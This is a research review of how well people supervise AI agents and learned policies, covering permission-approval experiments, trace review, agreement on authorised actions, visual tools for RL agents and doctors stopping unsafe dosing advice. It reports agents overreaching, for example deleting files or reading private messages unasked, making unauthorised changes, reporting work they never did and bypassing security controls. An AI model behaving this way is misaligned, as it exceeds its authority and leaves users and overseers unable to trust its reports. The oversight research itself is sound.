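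Other studies have found similar habits outside such tests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. In another, 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing it in full. The paper also cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them.

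Researchers can also test whether people can find information in a trace. In the study of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long runs, eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. This is a fair test of a search tool but, like the prediction tasks used with game agents, it doesn't measure whether people can judge if the behaviour was acceptable.

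### Approving actions one at a time

Checking a finished run is too late to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file, so many systems ask the user for approval before acting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use this chance to object. The study received 121 complete submissions from people outside the software industry and kept 113 after applying exclusion rules fixed in advance.

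Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel. The day's tasks required 11 of the 18 actions it attempted. The other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying travel insurance for $12, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading the user's private messages. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model cleared some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

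| Condition | Participants | Overreaching actions let through per person, out of 7 | Share let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 2.8 | 40% |
| Model review first | 44 | 3.2 | 46% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 4.2 | 60% |

After adjustment for the action and its order, people with standing rules blocked overreach 20.1 percentage points less often than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked it 14.5 points less often than the model-review group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Nineteen of the 35 people with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended. When those 19 were excluded, the difference from the group asked to approve each action was 25 points.

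The rules offered little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions it asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out in this group, participants had manually approved 133. No required action involved private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them, but only ten of the 35 participants chose one.

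People who had to approve or deny every action denied 60% of the overreaching ones and 6% of the required ones. That resembles the browser experiment, where people with the ordinary display rejected 54% of wrong results and 8% of correct ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion is about 0.65 in both cases, meaning that people leaned towards acceptance. The permission study had no long trace to read. Each request was a single plain line, such as "Read your private messages", and decisions took about eight seconds on average. Shorter traces alone are therefore unlikely to make people reject much more.

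The rarity of overreach doesn't explain the approvals well either. In the model-review group, the model sent people ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones, so 70% of the requests they saw were overreach, compared with 39% in the group that had to decide on every action. If people had missed overreach mainly because it was rare, the model-review group should have blocked more of it. It blocked slightly less, perhaps because people assumed that the model had already filtered out anything bad.

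But approving an action that nobody requested isn't necessarily a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The study counted this as overreach, though many travellers would welcome it. Without that action, the share of overreaching actions that this group let through falls from 40% to 32%.

A final screen asked participants to mark each executed action as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Their answers would help separate welcome extra actions from regretted ones, but Yan does not list them among the study's outcome measures. Answers from before the task are a rougher guide. In the group with standing rules, participants decided by hand on 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds once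 they saw the details.

Participants reported a strong sense of control in all three conditions, including the one in which most overreach went through. They had no real money or messages at stake, and sessions took about 11 minutes. People might check requests more carefully if their own bank accounts were at stake, but they might also stop reading the requests after several hundred.

### Whether people agree on what was authorised

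In the permission study, the researcher decided which actions were required and which were overreaching. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a similar distinction against other people's judgement. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, software compares the agent's changes with a list of those the user has authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on a linked internal ticket, and the software counted the comment as unauthorised. Across all models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal included at least one unauthorised change.

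Three volunteers who didn't know the software's verdicts then labelled 106 actions from 62 of the tasks "authorised", "not authorised" or "unsure". Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and allows more than two raters, was 0.63. That is substantial agreement by the usual conventions, but the raters answered "unsure" 75 times out of 318 and reached no clear majority on 28 of the 106 actions.

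A majority of people agreed on a verdict for 78 of the 106 actions, and that verdict matched the software's in 72 cases (92%). In the other six, the majority accepted an action that the software had flagged. The software flagged 58 actions in all, and no majority rejected any of the 48 it permitted. If the 28 undecided actions count as unconfirmed, a majority supported the software's verdict on only 68% of the sample.

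This complicates any hit rate for agent oversight. A participant who calls a drive safe when the simulated car hits a wall is wrong, but one who accepts a run in which an agent added an unrequested comment to a ticket may have overlooked the comment, or may think that a good assistant would have written it. The number of faults also depends on which changes count. If only changes visible to people outside the organisation count, the share of runs with an unauthorised change falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

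The raters had an easier job than someone supervising an agent because they received each action separately and didn't have to find it in a trace. The kappa is also a rough estimate, since there were only three raters. Still, the browser studies show similarly loose standards. One participant noticed that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

### What users say they notice

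Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about failures in work they had delegated to agents. They sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 types of failure, such as ignoring an instruction, reporting work that the agent never did, or bypassing a security control. Each participant then read scenarios for five types and said whether they had experienced each failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type. The results are self-reports, so they show what users believe they would notice.

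Participants expected the types of failure they rated as more serious to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types). Bypassing a security control and acting on important matters without asking were among the types rated both serious and hard to notice. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach users what to look for, but the same pattern would appear even if it taught them nothing, because people can report only the failures they noticed.

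What users report also depends on what they remember. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 types. After seeing the scenarios, at least one participant reported having experienced each type. Thirteen of 16 had encountered an agent that flattered them or apologised too much, although nobody had mentioned this unprompted. Only one of 14 reported an agent exposing private information. Such failures may be rare, or users may not see them, and we can't tell which from a survey of users.

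## Working sessions and structured reviews by people who know the field

Researchers can watch specialists inspect a policy instead of relying on users' memories. This is the usual form of evaluation in visual analytics, which builds interactive displays for complex data. A few people who know the subject try a new tool on a real example, say aloud what they are thinking, and then answer questions about it. The researchers report what participants noticed and what changes they suggested. None of the first four studies below reports how often participants judged a policy correctly.

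### Three researchers and an agent's memory

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents a tool for examining the memory of an agent that plays a version of the video game Doom. The agent has to collect green armour, red armour, a health pack and a blue sphere in that order, and it dies if it takes one out of order. It sees only what is in front of it, so its network carries a memory of 128 numbers from each step to the next. DRLViz draws this memory as a heat map, with a row for each number and a column for each step. Other panels show the agent's view, its path and the probability of each action.

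Three reinforcement-learning researchers from two laboratories took part. After a ten-minute demonstration, each explored recorded runs for 35 minutes while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire and discussed the tool, DRLViz. The first participant had designed both the agent and its task, so he knew far more about this agent than an outside assessor would. He was also the main collaborator on DRLViz and so had a stake in it.

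He noticed that the agent turned right for almost 15 steps to get out of a dead end, and that it entered the same dead end twice. He concluded that its memory held no record of the place. He also found two memory values that were active while the agent looked for the last item, and thought they were flags showing that it had picked up the health pack. But both became active four steps before the pickup, so they may represent something else, such as the pack being close.

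The second participant used saliency maps. When the blue sphere came into view too early, the map didn't highlight it, and the memory didn't visibly change. Once the agent had the other three items, the map did highlight the sphere. He first thought the agent hadn't perceived the sphere earlier, then decided it had ignored the sphere on purpose. The recording doesn't show which explanation is right.

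The third participant found a memory value that switched from negative to positive when the green armour came into view, and read it as a flag for having seen that armour. He then looked at other runs and found one that began with no armour in view. The value started near zero there, although his reading implied that it should be negative. He realised that in the first run the red armour had been in view from the start. After revising his reading twice, he took the value to record whether the agent has seen any armour and whether it has collected the green one. His first reading had fitted one run and failed on another, which is a good reason to distrust insights checked on only one run.

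Jaunet and colleagues themselves write that DRLViz may be unable to confirm or refute what the participants noticed, and that the observations are hints for hypotheses to test outside the tool, for example with statistics. One could test a supposed flag directly by changing it mid-run and seeing whether the agent goes for the wrong item. Jaunet and colleagues made a larger change of this kind in a simpler game, where they kept the more active half of the agent's 512-number memory and set the rest to zero. The agent then survived for 494 steps on average instead of 504, so it seems to have needed at most half of its memory. The researchers didn't report such a test for the individual flags.

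All three participants also found the memory zoom hard to use. Their own reports are enough to support this finding, because users know best what gives them trouble.

### Asking a drug policy "Why?"

The DRLViz participants were experts in machine learning. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer for people who know the task instead. The tool, presented in *Why?*, answers three kinds of question about a policy. One example policy treats simulated HIV patients. The state consists of six measurements, including infected white blood cells, free virus and immune response. The policy can give no drugs, either of two types, or both.

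The software trains a decision tree to copy the policy. If the user asks "Why?" about a treatment, the software follows the tree from the top to the patient's state and lists the conditions along the way as ranges of measurements. For "Why not?", it finds the most similar state in which the policy chooses the alternative treatment and shows the conditions for both states. For "When?", it lists the three most common sets of conditions that lead to a given treatment.

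The tree agreed with the policy in at least 99% of states, but for HIV the tool contained only 568 states from a continuous range of possible patients. The software picked them with the HIGHLIGHTS importance score, which can miss dangers that the network hasn't learned. A user who asks good questions about these 568 states still learns little about other states.

The three specialists who tried PolicyExplainer were HIV and vaccine researchers with at least four years' experience and no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. Over several weeks, they took part in interviews and in *pair analytics* sessions, in which a visualisation expert operates the tool and the specialist decides what to investigate. The specialist doesn't have to learn the controls, and the conversation gives the study team a record of the specialist's reasoning. All three called PolicyExplainer easy to use, but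 this is weaker evidence of usability because someone else was operating it.

One of the three noticed a patient state that stood apart from the rest, and said a cluster of states suggested the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. It is reasonable to look for this consistency, but a policy that undertreated every patient of a certain type would look just as consistent. Two of the three said the questions helped them think through other options. They also suggested improvements, such as showing confidence instead of Q-values and letting the policy adapt to a physician's response.

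Mishra and colleagues conclude that such systems can promote trust among people who don't know reinforcement learning. Their paper doesn't mention the HIV researchers rejecting any recommendation, and the sessions didn't include a deliberately faulty policy, so we can't tell whether the researchers would have objected to a bad treatment.

A separate study compared PolicyExplainer with written explanations. Ten computer science graduate students, with little or no experience of reinforcement learning, studied explanations of a simulated taxi's decisions and told the researcher when they thought they understood. This took an average of 40 seconds for "Why?", 59 for "Why not?" and 56 for "When?" with PolicyExplainer's visual explanations, and 98, 87 and 56 seconds with text. Several students gave up on the text, so the times aren't a fair comparison. Every student rated the visual explanations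 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, and nobody rated the text above 5.

The text was clearly unpleasant to read. It is less clear whether the pictures improved understanding, because the researchers timed how long each student took to feel sure but didn't test what the student had understood.

The students also explored a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered one before fetching the other. This odd habit resembled a deliberately planted flaw. All ten students found this robot the most interesting example, and the paper reports that the explanations helped them understand its reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many students could correctly state the robot's rule, which would have been easy to test by asking each of them to write it down.

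### A surprise that led to a repair

An insight from a working session is much more convincing when it leads to a successful repair. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a robot that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball to the centre. The policy had trained in simulation with a single friction value. The researchers tested it with ten friction values and 12 starting positions, and their tool grouped the ball's paths by shape.

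Two kinds of failure stood out. The ball sometimes got stuck on rougher surfaces and sometimes rolled past a gate on smoother ones. The expert who had built the policy expected the second problem, since a faster ball is harder to control. But he was surprised that it happened mainly when the ball started at the top right, because he had assumed the starting position wouldn't matter.

The team then trained the policy for another 300 steps, always starting from the top right, and repeated the tests. The ball no longer rolled past the gate. Training from random starting positions took about 10,000 extra steps to fix the same problem. This is good evidence that the starting position mattered and that the display helped the expert find something useful. It doesn't show that the new policy was better overall, because the team doesn't report what happened to the cases where the ball got stuck, and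 extra training had made some of the Racetrack policies worse in places.

A second finding from the same tool is weaker. The researchers picked out a pattern in the network's memory just before the ball rolled past the gate, then searched all the runs for similar patterns. In the six closest matches, the ball rolled past the same gate. They take this as confirmation that the pattern contributed to the failure, but a pattern that merely accompanies the failure would give the same result. To test whether it contributed, they would have to change the pattern during a run, which they list as future work.

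The paper presents these findings as use cases, which are worked examples by people who know the tool. The policy came from earlier work led by Jeroen van Baar, who also co-wrote the paper, so the expert was probably judging a tool he had helped to create. A use case shows that somebody can find a problem this way, but not how many other people would or how many problems the expert missed.

### How much a small session can establish

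Larger groups don't help with this if the researchers collect only ratings. The 12 participants in the *MyoInteract* workshop each designed a pointing or button-pressing task, trained a simulated arm to do it, and spent about five minutes judging the result from videos and charts. On average, they rated the ease of assessing the policy's quality at 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most were satisfied with what they had trained. Some noticed defects, such as jittery movement, and proposed changes to the reward.

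These are sensible observations. One participant wanted far fewer metrics and a better description of "what exactly am I seeing here". The average of 3.75, however, measures how easy the judgement felt. The software already records how often the arm reaches each target, so researchers could hide those figures, ask people to estimate them from the videos and compare the two. That would replace a subjective measure with an objective one, with almost no extra work.

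Small sessions are good at finding common problems with a tool. If a confusing control troubles half of all specialists, there is an 88% chance it will trouble at least one of three participants. Small sessions can also show how specialists reason, as when the DRLViz participant revised his idea about the armour. They can produce hypotheses worth testing too, as the maze sessions did.

Testing three specialists can't give a useful estimate of the hit rate, the share of users who find a flaw, even when the flaw is planted and there is a correct answer. If the true hit rate were only 37%, all three would still find the flaw about 5% of the time, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. A perfect score from three specialists would therefore be compatible with most users missing the flaw.

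### After-Action Review for AI

The three DRLViz participants took different routes through the same recordings and noticed different things. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) argue in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that without a rigorous process, two people may judge the same agent very differently only because they used different methods. To prevent this, they give every assessor the same questions in the same order.

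The questions come from the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to assess people's decisions. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapted the review for reinforcement-learning agents. For a chosen decision, the assessor writes down what was supposed to happen, then what happened and why. In a later version, the assessor also writes down what should change.

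The team applied the procedure to Tug-of-War, a game they built with the software behind the strategy game StarCraft 2. Two AI players fight in a top and a bottom lane, and each has a base in both. Every 30 seconds, for at most 40 rounds, they decide which troops to buy and where to send them. The three types of troops beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases.

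The agent under review uses three neural networks. One picks out promising moves, one predicts the position after each move and the opponent's reply, and one estimates the chance of winning from that position. Together they produce a tree of possible futures two rounds deep, which the assessor can inspect.

*Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, describes how an invented user, Jane, analyses a lost game. Jane knows StarCraft 2 but not AI. She sees on a chart that the agent's bottom base starts to lose health at decision 13, so she looks at the decisions just before it.

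*What was supposed to happen?* At decision 11, the opponent bought nine Marines for the bottom lane, though the agent had predicted one unit of another type. The opponent's base in that lane was also weak. Jane therefore writes that at decision 12 the agent should buy something for the bottom lane.

To answer "What happened?", she plays the recording, which shows the agent buying troops for the top lane. She notes that it has left itself vulnerable in the bottom lane, and guesses that it is trying to win the top lane before it loses the bottom one.

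*Why did it happen?* Jane opens the tree for this decision. The agent gave most of its options, including many purchases for the bottom lane, a 98% to 99% chance of winning. She concludes that it considered the threat but underestimated how urgent it was.

She recommends training the agent more in positions where it has large forces in one lane and the enemy has a small advantage in the other.

Jane had to write down her prediction before she saw the move. This should help prevent a mistake people made in the browser studies, where they accepted wrong results because the agent's process looked reasonable. It is easy to think of a reason for a move after watching it, but harder if you have already written down a different prediction.

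But a surprising move isn't necessarily a mistake, since the agent might also have lost if it had followed Jane's plan. Developers could check by restarting the game many times from decision 12 and having the agent buy in the bottom lane, but the scenario doesn't include this step.

At decision 13, Jane finds stronger evidence of a fault. Two options differ by a single Marine, the weakest unit in the game, yet the agent estimates a 98.7% chance of winning for one and 0.5% for the other. It is unlikely that both estimates are right. Jane attributes the difference to the network that predicts the next position, though the network that estimates the chance of winning could also cause it.

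Some faults are certain because they contradict the rules of the game. A base can lose health but never regain it, so a tree that predicts rising health must be wrong, whatever the best strategy is. The agent may still choose a good move despite this error in its reasoning if the false prediction lies in a branch that doesn't affect its decision.

### Whether the procedure helps people find faults

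The evidence for the procedure got stronger over time. In their qualitative study, Mai and colleagues found both strengths and weaknesses in the procedure. In the 2021 article, Dodge and colleagues report that participants said the questions helped them organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent. They also considered the agent from many perspectives and used the tree to show that some of its predictions were false.

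In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues then tested the procedure against a comparison group that didn't use it. They argue that users have to locate an agent's bugs to know when they can rely on it, so an overall pass or fail is not enough. Participants who used the procedure also answered questions asking them to locate and describe faults, such as the impossible rise in a base's health. On average, they were almost six times as likely as the comparison group to find any particular bug.

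*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a summary of the project by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, reports significant improvements in both recall (the hit rate) and precision (the share of reported faults that are real). The participants therefore didn't raise their hit rate by calling everything faulty.

A ratio of six could come from very different detection rates, such as 30% against 5% or 90% against 15%. If it is the ratio of two overall hit rates, the comparison group found at most about 17% of the bugs, because the higher rate can't exceed 100%. People working without the procedure therefore probably missed most of the bugs.

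This is an unusually good result for a way of structuring people's thinking. Neither the written explanations in Narayan's robot lessons nor the route-building exercise in the follow-up to Siu's experiment produced a significant improvement. After-Action Review may have worked better because people compare a particular decision with a particular expectation. The study tested the predictions, the written descriptions and the questions about faults together, so it can't show which of them made the difference.

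The team describes its participants as domain experts or "domain-knowledgeable" users. The domain here is a strategy game, and Tabatabai and colleagues apply the term to Jane because she is familiar with StarCraft 2. Familiarity with a game allows people to recognise a poor move, but it isn't a professional qualification. The experiment is therefore evidence about people who know such games, not about engineers or doctors who approve policies for a living.

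The studies also made problems easier to find. According to Tabatabai and colleagues, the researchers selected decisions with known problems for participants to analyse. In an ordinary review, assessors would have to find the bad decisions first, and their precision would probably be lower because most decisions would be sound.

The tool in Jane's scenario is meant to solve the search problem. It adds charts of the whole game so that the assessor can choose which decisions to review, and it asks her to write down why she chose them. Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate the new version with this scenario but report no user study of it. The charts helped Jane because the agent had lost, and she could trace the falling health of its base back to the decisions that mattered. An assessor who reviews a policy before anyone has seen it fail has no failure to trace back from.

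## Clinicians judging learned treatment policies

Most evidence about how working professionals judge learned policies comes from medicine, much of it from intensive care. The doctors in these studies treat the relevant condition for a living, unlike the students who inspected driving policies or the gamers who reviewed a strategy-game agent. But when a doctor calls a recommended dose wrong, researchers often have no independent way to check whether she is right, a problem that studies of simulated driving don't have.

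### Why sepsis has no agreed dose

The usual test case is sepsis, in which the body's response to infection damages its organs. Doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Giving far too much or too little of either can be fatal.

In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023). Every four hours, it assigns a patient to one of 750 states using vital signs, blood tests and similar data. It then chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It estimates the value of each action in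 each state, called a Q-value, from what happened to past patients, with survival as the reward.

There is no list of correct doses to check these choices against. Treatment consists of many decisions over several days, so it is rarely possible to trace a death to one of them. A patient who survived might also have survived on half the fluid. Guidelines recommend starting with fluids and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but leave room to adapt this to the patient. The research also conflicts. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites one study that linked the guidelines' first-day fluid volumes to higher mortality, another that favoured earlier and more aggressive use of a vasopressor, and a third that put aggressive fluid treatment first.

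### Stopping unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would notice dangerous AI advice. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six patients in a simulation suite, with a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctors prescribed an hourly dose of fluid and vasopressor and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their prescription. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

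The researchers invented all the recommendations. Each doctor saw six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe because they involved extreme under- or overdosing. In one unsafe case, the AI recommended a large increase in vasopressors for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The recommendation for the first patient was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients.

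Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones, or about 63 and 44 cases. These are a hit rate and a false alarm rate, so they give a sensitivity of

d′ = z(83%) − z(29%) = 0.95 + 0.55 ≈ 1.5

The doctors were slightly inclined to stop advice, with a criterion of about −0.2. People who checked browser agents or approved an assistant's actions leaned the other way, with a criterion of about 0.65.

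The abstract gives a higher figure, 92%, for the rejection of unsafe advice. It includes cases in which the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the reasonable assumption that a senior colleague would probably have rejected it. But the abstract compares this with a figure for safe advice, 29%, that leaves out such requests. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36% of safe recommendations, so including these requests would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how often doctors both stopped a recommendation and asked for a senior opinion on it. If only stopped recommendations are counted, the rates are 83% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice.

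Most stops would be mistaken if unsafe advice were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop about 42 of them and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only 13% of stops would be right. In the experiment, where a third of the advice was unsafe, 59% of stops were right. But an unnecessary stop may do little harm if the doctor then prescribes what she would have given anyway.

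Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The juniors were much more likely to ask for a second opinion (70% against 28%). After one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, then accepted advice they had intended to stop.

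### How far the 83% goes

The unsafe advice was easy to recognise. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses because it is hard to prove that a moderately unusual dose causes harm, and they acknowledge that this may have raised the stopping rate. On average, the doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe ones by 0.04. A policy that gave slightly too much to one type of patient would be much harder to catch. Doctors can do far worse when AI advice is wrong but not outlandish. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin condition.

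The procedure also helped the doctors. They had to write down their own dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with, and the researchers asked them whether they would stop each recommendation. The doctors had no time limit and no other patients waiting. A busy doctor who sees a recommendation on a screen gets none of this help.

The 29% is hard to interpret for a different reason. Given the same information, the doctors prescribed very different doses before they saw any advice. Among the 19 whose eye movements the researchers could record, a doctor's fluid dose differed from the group's average for that patient by an average of 217 millilitres an hour. Seeing a safe recommendation changed fluid doses by an average of only 80 millilitres an hour. A doctor who prefers to give little fluid may have stopped "safe" advice that a colleague would have followed, perhaps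 for good clinical reasons. Some of the false alarms may therefore be disagreements between competent doctors.

### What the doctors looked at

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where those 19 doctors looked. The glasses recorded *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation and 704 after a safe one. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation, so they don't seem to have rechecked the evidence to work out what was wrong.

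The screen also showed four explanations. One showed how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives, and another gave the predicted effect on short-term mortality. The third listed the five measurements that had most influenced the advice, and the fourth listed the three most influential past patients. In theory, an explanation helps a doctor reject bad advice by showing her how the system went wrong. If so, she ought to study it more closely when the advice looks odd.

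Doctors made an average of 94 fixations on each explanation in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, an increase of 25% that was not statistically significant. This is not far below the 37% increase for the whole screen, and the researchers calculated that they had too few doctors to detect a difference of this size. The result is therefore weak evidence that doctors ignored the explanations, and even weaker evidence about senior doctors, who made up only six of the 19.

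Doctors gave the explanations an average usefulness rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. The ratings could still be right, because someone can take in a short explanation at a glance. An earlier experiment that measured influence more directly found the same mismatch.

### Whether explanations change prescriptions

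In that experiment, Nagendran and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients, using written cases on a computer. For some patients, the doctors saw only the case. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a chart of the measurements behind it.

Seeing the AI recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with doctors who saw only the case, and by 85 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation. Doctors who called the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice any more closely than the others. Some participants said the measurements in the chart made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose.

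The experiment measured how much the advice changed doctors' doses. A change of 90 millilitres got the same score whether it made the dose better or worse. The researchers couldn't tell which had happened because there was no agreed correct dose.

They did find that advice could make doctors disagree more. When a recommendation was higher than what doctors prescribed unaided, prescriptions became more varied, presumably because some doctors followed it and others didn't. When it was lower, prescriptions became more alike. Hospitals often want decision aids to reduce differences between doctors, but these results suggest an aid could increase them for some patients.

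### Taking part of the advice

A doctor can also accept one part of a recommendation and reject another. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on newer records. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud as they decided how to treat four patients from the database, three of them with the AI's advice. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients.

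Clinicians made the same choice as the AI in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice, and in 33% when they didn't. Explanations raised their confidence but didn't change how often they agreed. The recordings showed four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Ignored the advice in every case | 7 |
| Took some parts and rejected or delayed others | 12 |
| Either followed the advice completely or overruled it | 3 |
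| Accepted at least part of it every time | 2 |

The researchers said the largest group "negotiated". One clinician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Counts of hits and false alarms can't capture such a decision, because the clinician neither rejected the advice nor followed it.

The comments also show what professional knowledge adds. The AI sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A student could not have spotted the problem from the number alone. The dose was so low because the researchers had divided past doses into five levels with roughly equal numbers of cases. Patients receive little fluid in most four-hour periods, so all the levels were low. Eleven clinicians also said they would normally get information the policy lacked by examining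 the patient before deciding, for example by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help.

Other objections are harder to evaluate. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, and one said doctors "never jump straight to vasopressors". But Sivaraman and colleagues cite some evidence that giving vasopressors early may help, so the AI could have been right.

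### Marking doctors against an expert panel

A later experiment used an expert panel's ratings because there were no correct answers to judge decisions against. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), five critical-care physicians with at least 15 years' experience rated every treatment option for six difficult patients, from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The highest-rated options for each patient counted as optimal. Another 228 US critical-care physicians then each chose treatments for four to six of these patients.

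The advice came from a real model, though not one trained by reinforcement learning. It finds the 100 most similar past patients, compares the death rates of those who received each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. Some of these rates must come from a handful of people. The model could also recommend a treatment that is a sign of recovery rather than its cause. In an example screen from the study, it recommends stopping fluids and vasopressors, but patients whose doctors stopped both may already have been getting better.

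One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also treated one patient without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
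| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than unaided physicians, but not significantly (p = 0.077). The only significant difference between groups was between physicians who saw a single recommendation and those who saw options to avoid. The p-value was 0.002 for the share of optimal choices but 0.049 in the preplanned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings. The advantage of the single recommendation is therefore less certain than the main result suggests.

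Physicians shown a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. When it was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, such as the same fluid plan with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbours were optimal far more often than more distant options. Sivaraman and colleagues think the unexpected advice made physicians reconsider the case. They added this analysis after collecting the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

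The panel is also an uncertain standard. For 28 of the 88 treatment options, the five experts' ratings differed by more than three points, so they had to settle on a score through discussion. For at least one patient, even the best option got only 5 out of 7. The 228 physicians also disagreed, choosing an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient when they had no advice.

### Reading a whole treatment policy

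In all these experiments, doctors saw the patient's details and judged one recommendation at a time. Zhang and colleagues restricted the decisions that a policy for treating hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure) could make, which made it possible to inspect the whole policy.

The researchers searched the records of 15,653 intensive care stays for groups of similar patients whom doctors had treated differently. They found 19 such groups, which they call *decision regions*. In each region, the policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, and fluids with vasopressors. Everywhere else, it follows usual practice. The whole policy therefore fits in one small chart, and the researchers could show three versions, each trained on a different reward, alongside what doctors did.

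Someone who knows intensive care can read such a chart critically. In region 2, blood pressure was slightly low but most other measurements were normal. Doctors tended to give vasopressors, as did the version rewarded for raising blood pressure. The two versions rewarded for survival or a lower risk of death recommended no treatment, and the article describes this caution as reasonable. In regions 6 and 7, the policy recommended fluids and vasopressors together for patients who had already received a lot of treatment. Doctors often withhold fluids from such patients because the fluid can enter the lungs, and the article marks these regions for further investigation.

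The most worrying recommendations were in regions 17 and 18, which contained the patients with the most severe hypotension. Two of the versions recommended no treatment for them, which is easy to spot in a chart with 19 rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients had poor outcomes whatever their doctors did, and that the program therefore learned that treatment made little difference.

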